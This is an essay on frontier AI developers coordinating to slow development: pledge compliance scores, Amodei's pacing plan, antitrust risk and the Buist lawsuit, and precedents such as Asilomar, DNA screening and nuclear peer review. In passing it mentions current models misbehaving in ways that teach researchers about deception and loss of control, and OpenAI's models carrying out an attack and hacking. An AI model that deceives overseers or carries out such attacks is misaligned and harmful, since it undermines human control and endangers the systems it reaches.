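Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen signatories of the 2023 pledge. They split its eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taking the wording of each from the pledge. For example, the commitment on societal risks became four questions, including whether the company takes steps to protect children. A company got a point if its own public documents, as of the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count.

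The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple, which had signed only months earlier, scored lowest, at 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, had the six highest scores, all at least 60 per cent.

The companies scored lowest by far on the security of model weights, averaging 17 per cent. That commitment had three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia, which have both now signed the Accord. This is the most important of the eight commitments for dangerous capabilities, because anyone who steals the weights escapes every other form of restraint.

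But a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reasons not to describe their defences. Wang and colleagues accept that some companies may have kept promises without saying so. They also think the commitment to protect weights fit some signatories poorly, because several mostly use other companies' models.

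The scores can also overstate companies' performance, since the evidence came from the companies themselves. Anthropic was not among the eleven companies that scored zero, yet in 2026 it found thousands of security problems in its own systems. The study also could not establish whether the pledge changed any company's behaviour. For instance, OpenAI had already hired outsiders to probe GPT-4 before July 2023, so it would have earned some of its points without signing.

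Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges state what would count as proof, tailor duties to each kind of company, and require a public report after about six months. The Accord does rather badly by these standards. Its December dates are precise, but it applies the same four layers to Nvidia, mainly a chipmaker, as to OpenAI. The auditors report to a board committee, and the companies have not promised to publish the results.

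### Amodei's plan to slow down together

The idea of slowing down together was already circulating in July 2026, when staff at several leading companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes one signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, comparing the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more guarded but said in a podcast that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt.

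Amodei set out a plan on 12 September. Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in instructive ways, and he believes that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps:

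1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer accepts them, as Anthropic promised to do whether or not its rivals followed.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, so far as anyone can verify compliance.

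The middle step is the one that would restrain rivals. In an example from the law firm Holland & Knight, if a model could exploit software flaws at a certain success rate, its developer would have to obtain specified assurances about the model's alignment before continuing. Amodei also suggested limits on computing power, on how companies conduct training runs, and on the use of AI to improve AI.

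Altman and Musk expressed support the same day. So did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to a lawsuit described in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They supported the general idea, but none of them proposed a number or a date.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes President Trump as saying that AI taking over the world "is a HOAX". This doesn't answer Amodei, whose evidence included an attack that OpenAI's models had already carried out. Before the month ended, Trump was asking companies to stop their models from hacking. He seems to object to slowing down. Without his support, the companies would find it much harder to get legal protection for an agreement.

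China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, made a better argument. It compared the proposed agreement to a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", and described the call to slow down as a reaction to Chinese competition. Amodei's essay gives this reading some support, because he also writes of slowing China's progress and widening the American lead. In the assurance game, a rival joins only if it expects to gain from joint restraint. Chinese developers have little reason to trust a plan that promises to keep China behind, even if the danger it describes threatens them too.

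### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI sign a contract not to train more powerful models until June. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts read this as banning only unreasonable restraints, so the contract's legality would depend on how a court classified it.

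A plaintiff would first have to prove an agreement, and the signed contract is proof of one. If Anthropic had decided on its own to wait until June, and OpenAI had read the news and decided to wait too, neither would have broken section 1.

The court would then judge the agreement in one of two ways. Under the rule of reason, which covers most agreements between competitors, it weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. But some agreements, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, are illegal per se, meaning that the court condemns them without asking whether there was a good reason. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a coordinated pause looks like a restriction on output, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

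Felstead quotes the Supreme Court's statement in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about televised college football, that courts ordinarily condemn such limits per se. But the Court applied the rule of reason in that case, because a sports league cannot exist unless its teams agree on some restrictions, and still ruled against the NCAA. AI companies would struggle to use the same exception, since each can build and sell a model without agreeing on anything with the others.

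The contract might fail even under the rule of reason. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". AI companies may likewise be unable to defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is unsafe.

Felstead allows that AI could be different, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought anything from the companies. Amodei's argument is also stronger than the engineers', because racing to release a model leaves less time to test it, while a lower bid does not have to mean a worse bridge. A court might accept the distinction, but a company's lawyers still have to consider years of litigation, damages of three times the customers' losses, and lawsuits from state attorneys general even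 if the federal government approves.

The legal risk of an agreement to pause depends on its form. Felstead examines a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it. Other developers hear of the failure and pause work on similar models. Everyone resumes once the first developer has dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk is small if each company decides for itself whether to pause, but high if they all sign a contract to do so. The risk is intermediate if each company has a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This version is easier to defend than a shared contract, but one company's failure would still stop another from selling.

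A pause holds best when companies commit to it, check on one another and punish anyone who cheats. As Felstead observes, those same features help prove an illegal agreement. Economists have long used repeated games like the one described earlier to explain how companies keep prices high, and they found that cartels also depend on spotting cheats quickly. Antitrust law therefore aims to break the arrangements that would make a promise to hold back believable.

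### Limited protection from existing law

Congress has protected some cooperation between competitors. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge joint research ventures and certain work on standards by the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government in advance can also be sued privately only for actual damages, not triple damages, according to PolicyRisk's *Cooperative Research Program & Joint Venture Antitrust Rules*.

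Holland & Knight considers this protection only partial. If Anthropic and OpenAI set up a joint laboratory to study deception in models, the Act would probably help them. But the Act's definition of a joint venture excludes most agreements that restrict members' research outside the venture, which is the purpose of a pacing agreement.

Companies have also lost their main source of official advice. In December 2024 the federal antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors and told businesses to consult the statutes and past cases, as American Action Forum recounts. The agencies have since asked for comments on a replacement. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, wants courts ordinarily to apply the rule of reason to cooperation on safety testing, with safe harbours where appropriate. Its list of four kinds of cooperation that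 deserve this treatment does not include a slowdown.

Amodei proposes asking the government to mediate, or at least to issue a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. A letter from a federal agency promising not to sue would not be enough, because customers and states could still sue. A partial precedent is the federal government's use of the Defense Production Act in 2020 to sponsor a pandemic agreement among suppliers of medical equipment, which gave those who followed it a defence against antitrust claims. Unlike an agreement to slow AI, that agreement was meant to increase supply and had the government's support.

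### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI, in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly and that this makes a subscription worth less. They are asking for triple damages and a court order for the companies to stop.

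*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies almost entirely on executives' public statements, with no leaked emails or secret witnesses. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance. Two days after the essay, Altman wrote that "we do not believe we need to wait for an antitrust exemption" or for new law. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

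The plaintiffs use Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence of intent. A cautious lawyer would advise executives to say less about slowing down. Even a weak lawsuit could therefore do some damage, because rivals can't gain confidence in one another's restraint if nobody will talk about it.

This case looks fairly weak on the facts so far. Supporting an essay is much less than agreeing on a limit, and the plaintiffs will have to show that the companies agreed to something definite and that the plaintiffs were harmed by it. Harm may be hard to show, because Anthropic released new models in September and November, and METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Lehane's statement is the most awkward evidence for the companies because it suggests that there were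 private discussions, and the plaintiffs will want to see what was said.

If the plaintiffs did win, the damages could be large. Suppose a million subscribers each paid $20 a month, and a court found that the slowdown had cost them a tenth of the value of their subscriptions for a year. Their loss would be $24 million, and tripling it would bring the award to $72 million. On paper, then, American law can punish companies more heavily for agreeing to restrain themselves than for breaking safety promises they made alone, because a first FTC order over a broken promise normally carries no fine.

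The plaintiffs' lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI could kill everyone if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation. Such an objection would very likely fail, because courts have long protected companies that jointly lobby the government.

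The case is at an early stage. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other companies and to invoke arbitration, and the plaintiffs opposed both moves in late October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused to let the company split off (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether the companies had made an unlawful agreement.

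### Cooperation that carries less risk

Companies can still do a good deal together. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists joint safety testing, sharing information and pooling resources as ways to reduce catastrophic risk, but worries that fear of antitrust law deters companies even from these. The table ranks the main options roughly from least to most risky.

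| Form of cooperation | Antitrust risk | What it does for restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety research | Very low | Lets every developer, including outsiders, protect its models better |
| Asking a government for a common rule | Very low | Nothing until the government acts |
| Adopting the same practice independently | Low, if each company really decides alone | Spreads cheap practices, but any company can stop |
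| Testing each other's released models | Low | Finds weak safeguards after the public has the model |
| Testing each other's unreleased models | Uncertain | Finds dangers earlier, but shows rivals what is coming |
| Separate contracts with one auditor who can trigger pauses | Substantial | Could stop several companies at once |
| A signed agreement to pause | High | Binds every signatory to the same limit |

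The options at the bottom would restrain companies most, but the ones at the top are worth more than they may seem. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress in safety makes pacing more likely to last, and companies can speed up that progress by publishing research, which doesn't require them to agree to any limits. Holland & Knight suggests that a court would view an agreement to invest in safety research together very differently from an agreement to slow down, if each company sets its own timetable.

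OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, the first exercise of its kind. They tested only publicly available models, and Lawfare suggests that fear of regulators may have been one reason. Testing unreleased models would do more good, since a rival has a strong motive to find faults and the developer could still fix them before release. A neutral evaluator could run the tests and send the results only to the developer, so neither company would learn the other's plans.

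Companies have already adopted some restraints independently. Within days of Anthropic's promise to accept embedded evaluators, OpenAI made the same promise without needing a contract between them. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for success, without needing anyone's permission.

The wording of a company's announcement can affect whether such a practice looks like collusion. "We will wait 14 days before using a new model for research on its successors" is a decision about the company's own conduct. "We will wait 14 days if OpenAI does" reads more like an offer, and the FTC has treated an invitation to collude as unlawful even when the rival did not accept. But a rival has more reason to believe the conditional promise. Companies can partly address this by each letting an evaluator publish whether it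 is keeping its own rule. OpenAI could then see that Anthropic was still waiting its 14 days and decide for itself whether to continue doing the same.

The antitrust risk of the Accord's regular meetings will depend on what the companies discuss. They can probably discuss how to test a model for hacking skill without much danger, but discussing when to release the next one would be much riskier. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, is a vice chairman of the task force that oversees the Accord, so one of the country's chief antitrust enforcers can hardly claim to be unaware of the meetings. But his role doesn't exempt the companies from antitrust law, and the Buist plaintiffs have already shown that they don't need the FTC to sue.

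### Developers outside the agreement

Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft, Amazon, AMD and Palantir had senior figures at the White House meeting where the six companies signed the Accord, but did not sign it. No Chinese developer signed either. Any of these companies could race while the signatories held back.

A simple calculation shows how much time a partial agreement can gain. Suppose the members are g months ahead of the fastest outsider, measured at the normal speed of progress. They slow to a fraction s of that speed, and the outsider carries on as before. Their lead then shrinks by 1 − s months every month, so the outsider catches up after

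T = g / (1 − s) months.

In that time the members make as much progress as they would normally have made in sT months. The time they gain is therefore

T − sT = (1 − s)T = g.

So the members gain exactly as much time as their lead, however sharply they slow down. With a six-month lead, they could work at half speed for a year or stop completely for six months, and either would delay them by six months.

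Amodei puts the American lead over China at 6 to 12 months and hopes for an extra year or two. On these figures, American companies could gain a year by slowing down alone only if the higher estimate is right, and they would then have no lead left. To gain two years, they would need Chinese developers to slow down as well. That explains why Amodei's plan includes both global coordination and measures to hold China back, although those measures make coordination harder to achieve. Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, the most important ingredient of a frontier model, and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up.

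The formula is probably too pessimistic in one way, because it assumes that outsiders progress at a fixed speed. Outsiders read the leaders' research and sometimes train on the answers of the leaders' models, so they are likely to slow down somewhat when the leaders do.

Zhipu, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, signed the Seoul safety commitments in 2024, and 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed their own safety commitments through an industry alliance that December. But none of the twelve frameworks that METR found a year later came from a Chinese company. Zhipu's Seoul pledge also did not stop it from publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, which is now one of the strongest open-weight models at hacking.

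Open weights are a problem inside the Accord as well as outside it. Nvidia publishes the weights of many of its models, and Meta has published several generations of its models. The Accord's controls apply while a company trains and deploys a model, so they cannot cover the copies that other people run once the weights are public. A limit that covered open-weight models would have to apply before publication, while the developer could still withhold the weights.

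New companies are even harder to include, since they may not exist when the others sign. The list of companies that mattered changed between the July 2023 pledge and the one three years later. Inflection was among the first seven signatories, but by the following spring Microsoft had hired most of its staff and it had stopped competing at the frontier. Musk announced xAI in the same month that Inflection signed. xAI did not join the 2023 pledge, but by the time of the second it had become a frontier developer, and Musk was one of the six at the White House.

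One way to reach newcomers is through their suppliers. A new developer needs chips, which it often buys from Nvidia or rents from a cloud provider, and either supplier could make the Accord's four controls a condition of a very large order. Each supplier would have to decide this alone, because a joint refusal to supply companies that had not signed could be an illegal boycott, and it might then lose the customer to a competitor. Nvidia has promised only to control its own models, and Amazon and Microsoft, which rent out much of the world's computing power, have not signed the Accord.

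## Turning repeated practice into a norm

A developer that has signed no agreement may still test its models before release, because its staff, customers and rivals would think worse of it if it didn't. A norm like this can influence companies that did not exist when the practice began, without anyone having to negotiate with them. It also carries less antitrust risk than a contract. But many practices never become norms, and a company can adopt a norm in name without changing much of what it does.

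### How conduct becomes expected

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes three stages in the life of a norm: emergence, cascade and internalisation. The paper is about states, and most of its examples come from women's suffrage and the laws of war.

A norm emerges when a few committed people try to persuade others that an accepted practice is wrong. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, was so affected by the battle of Solferino in 1859 that he helped found what became the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to convince army commanders that captured medical staff were not spoils of war. Such advocates usually act out of conviction and need an organisation that can gather information and reach decision-makers.

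The cascade begins once enough governments have accepted the norm. Others then follow quickly, even without pressure at home, because they want to look legitimate, to belong, and to think well of themselves. By 1930, more than 80 years after the campaign for women's suffrage began in the United States, 20 countries had given women the vote. About 48 more did so in the next 20 years. Finnemore and Sikkink estimate that a cascade rarely begins until about a third of all countries have accepted the norm.

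Which states accept a norm also matters. A critical state is one whose refusal would defeat the norm's purpose. Britain and France produced land mines, so their decision in 1997 to support a ban mattered more than support from a country that had never made or used any. The number of states supporting the ban rose from 60 in May of that year to 124 in December, although the United States did not join.

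When people have internalised a norm, they follow it without thinking. Hardly anyone now debates whether women should vote, for example. People internalise norms in large part through professional training and habit. Formal rules often help before that point, because they specify exactly what counts as a violation and how others should respond.

Many norms fail. Temperance never reached a tipping point, even though some of its campaigners also campaigned against slavery and for women's suffrage. Finnemore and Sikkink collect evidence that a norm spreads more easily if it is clear, resembles norms that people already hold, and protects innocent people from bodily harm with an obvious cause. "Do not help anyone make a biological weapon" does well on all three criteria, while "Develop AI responsibly" is too vague to do well on any.

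The theory needs care when applied to companies. Finnemore and Sikkink admit that nobody has explained why tipping happens or how to predict it, so people tend to identify the tipping point afterwards. A third of six leading developers is only two companies, so reaching that threshold would prove little. The idea of a critical participant is more useful, because a single developer that publishes the weights of a dangerous model can make everyone else's restraint ineffective.

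Finnemore and Sikkink also suggest looking for excuses to tell whether a norm exists. When the United States explained why it still needed land mines in Korea, it showed that it recognised the norm against them. By the same test, if a company skips a safety practice and feels no need to explain, and nobody complains, the practice is not a norm, however many companies follow it.

### What law can make of a practice

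A state can bind itself by making an announcement. In May 1973 Australia took France to the International Court of Justice over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the Pacific, and New Zealand brought a similar case. French leaders then said publicly that the tests would end. The court ruled in *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1974) that a public declaration creates a legal obligation if the state intends it to. The declaration need not be in writing, and other states do not have to accept it or give anything in return.

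The Court added that it would read such statements narrowly when they limit a state's freedom. The protection proved to be narrow. In 1995 New Zealand tried to reopen its case because France was testing underground, and the Court refused because the 1974 judgment had concerned only tests in the atmosphere. The Court had also never decided whether atmospheric tests were illegal. *Word Made Law*, a commentary on the judgments, suggests that France might well have ignored an unfavourable ruling.

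States can also make law through repeated conduct. A practice becomes international custom when states generally follow it because they believe the law requires it, not just because it is convenient or polite.

If Anthropic publicly promised never to release a certain kind of model, international law would not hold it to that promise. Even if every developer kept such a promise for 20 years, they would not create customary international law. In 2018 the UN's International Law Commission concluded that only the practice of states, and in some cases of international organisations, can contribute to custom, though other conduct may be relevant when lawyers assess what states do.

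Company practice has more influence in national courts, where it can help show what reasonable care requires. The leading American case is the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast. An evening weather broadcast warned of strong winds, but neither tug had a working radio receiver, and each lost a barge in the gale. Masters of other tows had taken shelter in the Delaware Breakwater after a milder forecast that morning.

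Only one company on the coast supplied its tugs with receivers, so the owner could say it had followed common practice. Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway. He wrote that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care, but "strictly it is never its measure", because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution.

An AI developer could therefore lose a negligence case for omitting a safeguard that only one rival uses. The rival's practice would help the injured party show that the safeguard was feasible. But Hand emphasised that a receiver was cheap and reasonably reliable. A court could follow his reasoning to require a well-established safety test, which costs little compared with training a model. It would be much more reluctant to rule that reasonable care required a company to give up selling the model.

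Legislators can also turn a practice into a statute, as California's did with safety frameworks. They had examples to copy and could see that companies could afford to comply. But legislators also risk copying the weaker examples.

### Four restraints outside AI

Scientists and companies have restrained themselves in other dangerous fields, with very different results.

| Restraint | What prompted it | Who took part | Who stood behind it |
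|---|---|---|---|
| Pause on recombinant DNA experiments, 1974–75 | Biologists' fears about their own work | Laboratories in many countries | Public research funders |
| Screening of DNA orders, since 2009 | A journalist's purchase of smallpox DNA | 5 companies at first, 23 by 2022 | Nobody with power to punish, until governments began to set conditions for research funding |
| Peer review of nuclear plants, since 1979 | The accident at Three Mile Island | Every American utility with a nuclear plant | A federal regulator and the industry's own insurer |
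| Responsible Care in the American chemical industry, since 1989 | The Bhopal disaster | About 180 companies in the late 1990s | A trade association that had expelled nobody for poor performance |

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some worried that bacteria carrying, for example, genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would insert DNA from animal viruses. Berg had already postponed an experiment of the second kind.

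Nobody seems to have broken the pause. It lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the estimated risk, including sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside them. They still ruled out the most dangerous experiments.

This pause is the most encouraging precedent for voluntary restraint, but the conditions were unusually good. It was short and covered a few experiments that few people knew how to do and hardly anyone was yet making money from. Most of the American scientists also depended on public grants. Berg's letter asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to consider writing guidelines, so anyone tempted to go ahead had to consider how it might affect their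 next grant application.

The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976 and made them a condition of funding. By then a commercial race was beginning, and the restraint came under more strain. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco who were trying to clone the rat insulin gene used carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved carrier. A year later a Harvard team went to a British military laboratory to work on human insulin, because the guidelines required the highest level of containment. The young company Genentech and its partners beat them by building the gene chemically, a method the guidelines did not restrict in the same way.

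The guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money. Most of these companies said they would follow them anyway, at a time when Congress was considering bills to make the guidelines compulsory. None of the bills passed, and the NIH relaxed the rules as experience reduced biologists' fears. The pause had held for seven months without any formal penalty, but compliance with the guidelines that followed depended on federal funding and, for companies, on the threat of a law.

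### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories can order DNA by sending a sequence to a company that makes it. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) reports that in 2006 a Guardian reporter had a segment of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat. Three years later, five companies agreed to check customers and the sequences they ordered. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* put the companies' combined share of the world's gene synthesis capacity at about 80 per cent.

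Under the protocol, if an order matches a dangerous organism or toxin, the company investigates the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make it. Members keep their records for at least eight years and may refuse any order and notify the authorities, according to GEN, a biotechnology magazine. But the consortium had no strong way to check that members continued to screen. EBRC found that a company had to demonstrate its screening to join, but was not required to demonstrate it again.

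The practice has lasted for 17 years even though it costs members money, but not every company has adopted it. After the consortium had gained many more members, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, again estimated its share of the market at 80 per cent and concluded that about one order in five probably went unscreened.

The one-third rule is a poor guide here because a criminal needs only one supplier that does not screen. By that rule, this norm was past its tipping point on the day the consortium began. But if suppliers that do not screen have a fifth of the market, a criminal who tried five suppliers at random, in proportion to their sales, would have about a two-in-three chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of finding one. A criminal who knew which companies did not screen would need only one attempt.

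Gammack, whose own company screens, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* why the last fifth does not. Screening delays orders and sometimes means turning away revenue, and a company that skips it may win the business. He wants Congress to require everyone to screen. He also warns that AI can redesign a dangerous sequence so that it no longer resembles anything in screeners' databases, so a company that faithfully followed the 2009 method could still miss it.

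Governments have begun to provide the missing pressure. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a federal screening system that covers publicly funded science but not other buyers. A Senate bill of January 2026 would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require screening by all gene-synthesis providers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the momentum partly to support from the industry and both political parties. She thinks foreign suppliers might adopt screening even without a treaty, to keep access to American customers.

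### Nuclear operators who inspect each other

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, American utilities realised that one careless operator could ruin the reputation of them all. In December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million in 2010, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which considered it as a model for oil companies.

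INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 prepared for two weeks, then spent two weeks at the plant. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, and the rest were on loan from the industry, though never from the utility under inspection. INPO paid its staff as well as the industry did, so it could hire people who understood the plants, which government inspectorates often can't do.

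Every plant received a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year INPO's president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 utilities and revealed the grades. Any executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. A 5 meant the plant's problems were serious enough to shut it down, and no plant had received one since the late 1980s. Outsiders did not see the grades, which made it easier for the executives to be frank with each other, but the public had to take the system on trust.

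The embarrassment of a bad grade was probably a strong motive, but INPO also had the backing of an insurer and a regulator. The utilities' joint insurer used the ratings to charge safer plants less. It required its customers to belong to INPO or show equivalent oversight, and a utility that left would probably have lost its insurance. INPO also reported serious problems to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which could close a plant.

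From 1984, for example, INPO inspectors found pervasive safety problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job. Letters and further inspections did not fix them. The NRC then ordered a shutdown, and an industry panel that INPO had convened condemned the owner's plan to restart the plant. Several top executives lost their jobs.

American plants have since had far fewer emergency shutdowns, and by 2010 the rate of radiation accidents was a sixth of its 1980s level. INPO probably contributed, but the figures do not separate its effect from those of tougher federal regulation and better equipment. The Union of Concerned Scientists has criticised some of INPO's inspections as too lenient and questioned whether a body that the industry funds can be impartial.

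INPO has always worked alongside a regulator and an insurer, so its record cannot show that peer pressure alone is enough. Its current difficulties suggest that it may not be. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) found that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. Some of the others may still join, including Aalo Atomics, which said it was too early to commit before it knew how the NRC would oversee small reactors. Meanwhile, the NRC plans to inspect existing plants less often, partly because it considers the industry's safety culture strong. If the NRC relies too heavily on INPO, it may weaken the regulatory threat that helped make INPO effective.

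Regulators have made that mistake in finance. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. In 2008, after the banks had badly misjudged the housing market, the commission's chairman ended the programme and called it "fundamentally flawed".

### Responsible Care

A leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The American public blamed the whole chemical industry, and favourable opinion of it fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that associations imposed them only in industries that the public distrusted or considered dangerous.

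The chemical industry's main trade association adopted Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The program had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to work at reducing pollution but set no amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result.

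King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used reports that 3,606 plants had to file with the federal government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by how little of it could be spilled before the law required a report, so a pound of the most toxic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest. For each plant they then calculated

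relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for a plant of that size in that line of business.

Members polluted more than comparable companies when the programme began, and they improved no faster afterwards. In some of the statistical models, they improved more slowly. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half, so a member could truthfully have reported great progress. Only the comparison with non-members showed that the programme probably had little to do with that progress.

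King and Lenox think this happened because companies with poor records joined for the good name and then did not do the required work. One of the association's board members described its enforcement as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could embarrass companies in meetings but had never expelled one for falling short, partly because antitrust law limits how competitors may punish each other.

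The study explains little of the variation between plants, and its negative effect is no longer statistically significant in the models that best allow for lasting differences between companies. Companies that expected trouble cutting pollution may also have been more likely to join, which would make the programme look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger corrected for this in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, which covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, and they too found no benefit on average. In several of their calculations, membership raised toxic air pollution for a given size of plant by 7 to 9 per cent, about as much as the industry usually improves in a year.

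The association has required outside certification since 2002, which is after the data in both studies end. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 per cent since 2017. The programme may be better now, but without figures for non-members, this reduction, like the earlier one, can't be attributed to it.

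INPO and Responsible Care both began after a disaster and relied on executives' fear of embarrassment. King and Lenox point out that INPO had fewer members, that regulation protected them from much of the usual competition, and that the NRC could punish those who cheated. They suggest that self-regulation needs penalties from "informed outsiders", people who know enough to spot a failure and have no stake in hiding it. Two programmes can't prove this, but the DNA companies' request for a law and the NIH's role after Asilomar both support it.

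### Which AI practices have become norms

Publishing a safety framework has reached the cascade stage among Western developers. The practice spread from one company to twelve in little more than two years. Companies that weaken their frameworks now usually publish their reasons, and Finnemore and Sikkink treat this kind of justification as evidence of a norm. California and the European Union have given the practice legal form. It has not spread to Chinese developers, whose participation is critical because they publish some of the strongest open-weight models.

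However, companies are mainly expected just to have such a document. No comparable norm requires a company to stop when it reaches its own limit. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it felt obliged to explain itself, but its sales kept growing. The documents resemble the early Responsible Care codes, in that most companies choose their own targets and judge their own progress. To find out whether frameworks work, a researcher would have to compare companies that have them with companies that do not, as King and Lenox did for Responsible Care. That is hardly possible yet, because there are so few developers and no common measure of safety.

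Companies' own testing before release is closer to being a norm, and the leading American developers almost take it for granted. Rivals and politicians notice when evidence of it is missing. In 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available before publishing a safety report, and 60 British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its Seoul commitments. That July xAI released Grok 4 without a report. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the company, and it published one the next month. Both companies could have ignored the complaints without breaking any law.

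But this norm is unclear because nobody has settled what counts as an adequate test. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposed a federal framework for the most capable models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) replied that there were no agreed methods for measuring even cyber and biological capabilities, and that the plan left a government centre to develop them later with the companies whose models it would measure. Until there is an agreed standard, a company can satisfy the norm with a weak test, much as a chemical company could satisfy its code by saving paper.

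Letting outsiders test a model before release is at an earlier stage, somewhere between emergence and a cascade. American developers can voluntarily submit models to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues for making this compulsory. Several leading companies have agreed to some outside testing or auditing. It is hard to tell how much their peers' expectations influenced them, because the government had already forced Anthropic to switch off two models and had delayed one of OpenAI's.

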